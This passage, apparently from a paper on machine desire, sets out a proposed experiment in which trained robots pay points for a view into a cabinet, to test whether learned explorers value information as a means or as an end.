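The following experiment combines these tests in the room with the cabinet. A robot visits each room once. The shelf holds a blue token worth 1 point. In one room out of ten the cabinet holds a gold token worth 5 points, and otherwise it is empty. The robot can take from the shelf or the cabinet, but not both. Before choosing, it can give up points to look into the cabinet through a window, and a sign shows how many.

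Without looking, the robot does best by taking the blue token. If it looks, it takes the gold token when there is one and the blue token otherwise, which brings in

$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$$

points on average. The view is therefore worth 0.4 points as a means.

Three things can make the view useless. A bar across the cabinet can stop the robot from taking anything out. Gold tokens can lose their value for a whole block of rooms, which the robot discovers by collecting a few in a hall without cabinets. A lamp by the door can show whether the cabinet is full.

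In training, the robot encounters bars, worthless gold and lamps only in rooms without a window, so it can learn what they mean without task reward ever training it to refuse a useless view. Training prices are below 0.3 points or above 1.2, so a robot that overvalues information by a few tenths of a point loses nothing. If training penalised such a robot, a negative result would show only that the outer loop had removed a desire for information, not that such desires don't arise.

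A bonus agent trains in the same rooms and receives an extra 0.6 for every new view. Both networks are then frozen, and the researchers vary the price to find the highest one each robot will pay:

| Situation | Wants information only as a means | Also wants it as an end, worth 0.2 | Bonus agent | Has a fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View is useful | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Some fixed price |
| Cabinet barred | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | The same price |
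| Gold worthless | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | The same price |
| Lamp shows the contents | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | The same price |

The figures assume robots that judge values exactly, so real robots would only come close to them. The change in price from row to row matters most. A robot that wants information only as a means should stop paying whenever the view becomes useless. A robot that also wants it as an end should pay less, but still something, unless the lamp has already told it what is inside. The bonus agent may pay even then, because its bonus rewarded new views rather than new knowledge. If the bonus agent refused every useless view, the test would be too weak to reveal anything about the learned explorer.

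The researchers would first have to check that each robot understood the situation. If the lamp shows that a barred cabinet is full, the robot should still go to the shelf. When gold is worthless, it should leave gold tokens alone. It should also be willing to give up a little for a useful view. A robot that explored only as a Thompson sampler does would fail this last check, because the window never yields a token.

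The robot should also face many useless views in a row, with its memory intact, so that any misunderstanding or stray desire has time to fade. If it keeps giving up about 0.2 for views of barred cabinets and worthless gold, while using the same evidence correctly when it collects tokens, that would be strong evidence against the view that it wants information only as a means. If it stops giving up anything for a view in all three situations, someone who thinks it wants information partly for its own sake would have to say that the desire was too weak to measure, or that this training had failed to produce one.

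The timescale view doesn't by itself predict how much a robot will give up for the window. It does predict that robots retrained in rooms where the cabinet was always barred would never learn to give up anything for it, but so do the views on either side. A sceptic about machine desire can accept any of these results, though a fixed routine would fit the sceptic's view best. If the amount the robot gave up followed the pattern expected of wanting information as a means or as an end, the sceptic would have to explain what the robot still lacked to count as having a desire.

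Testing one robot of each kind would not be enough. Some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks explored and others didn't, even though they all had the same task and the same reward. Similarly, some learned explorers might want information only as a means, while others with the same training but different starting weights might give up reward to see inside a cabinet they could never open.
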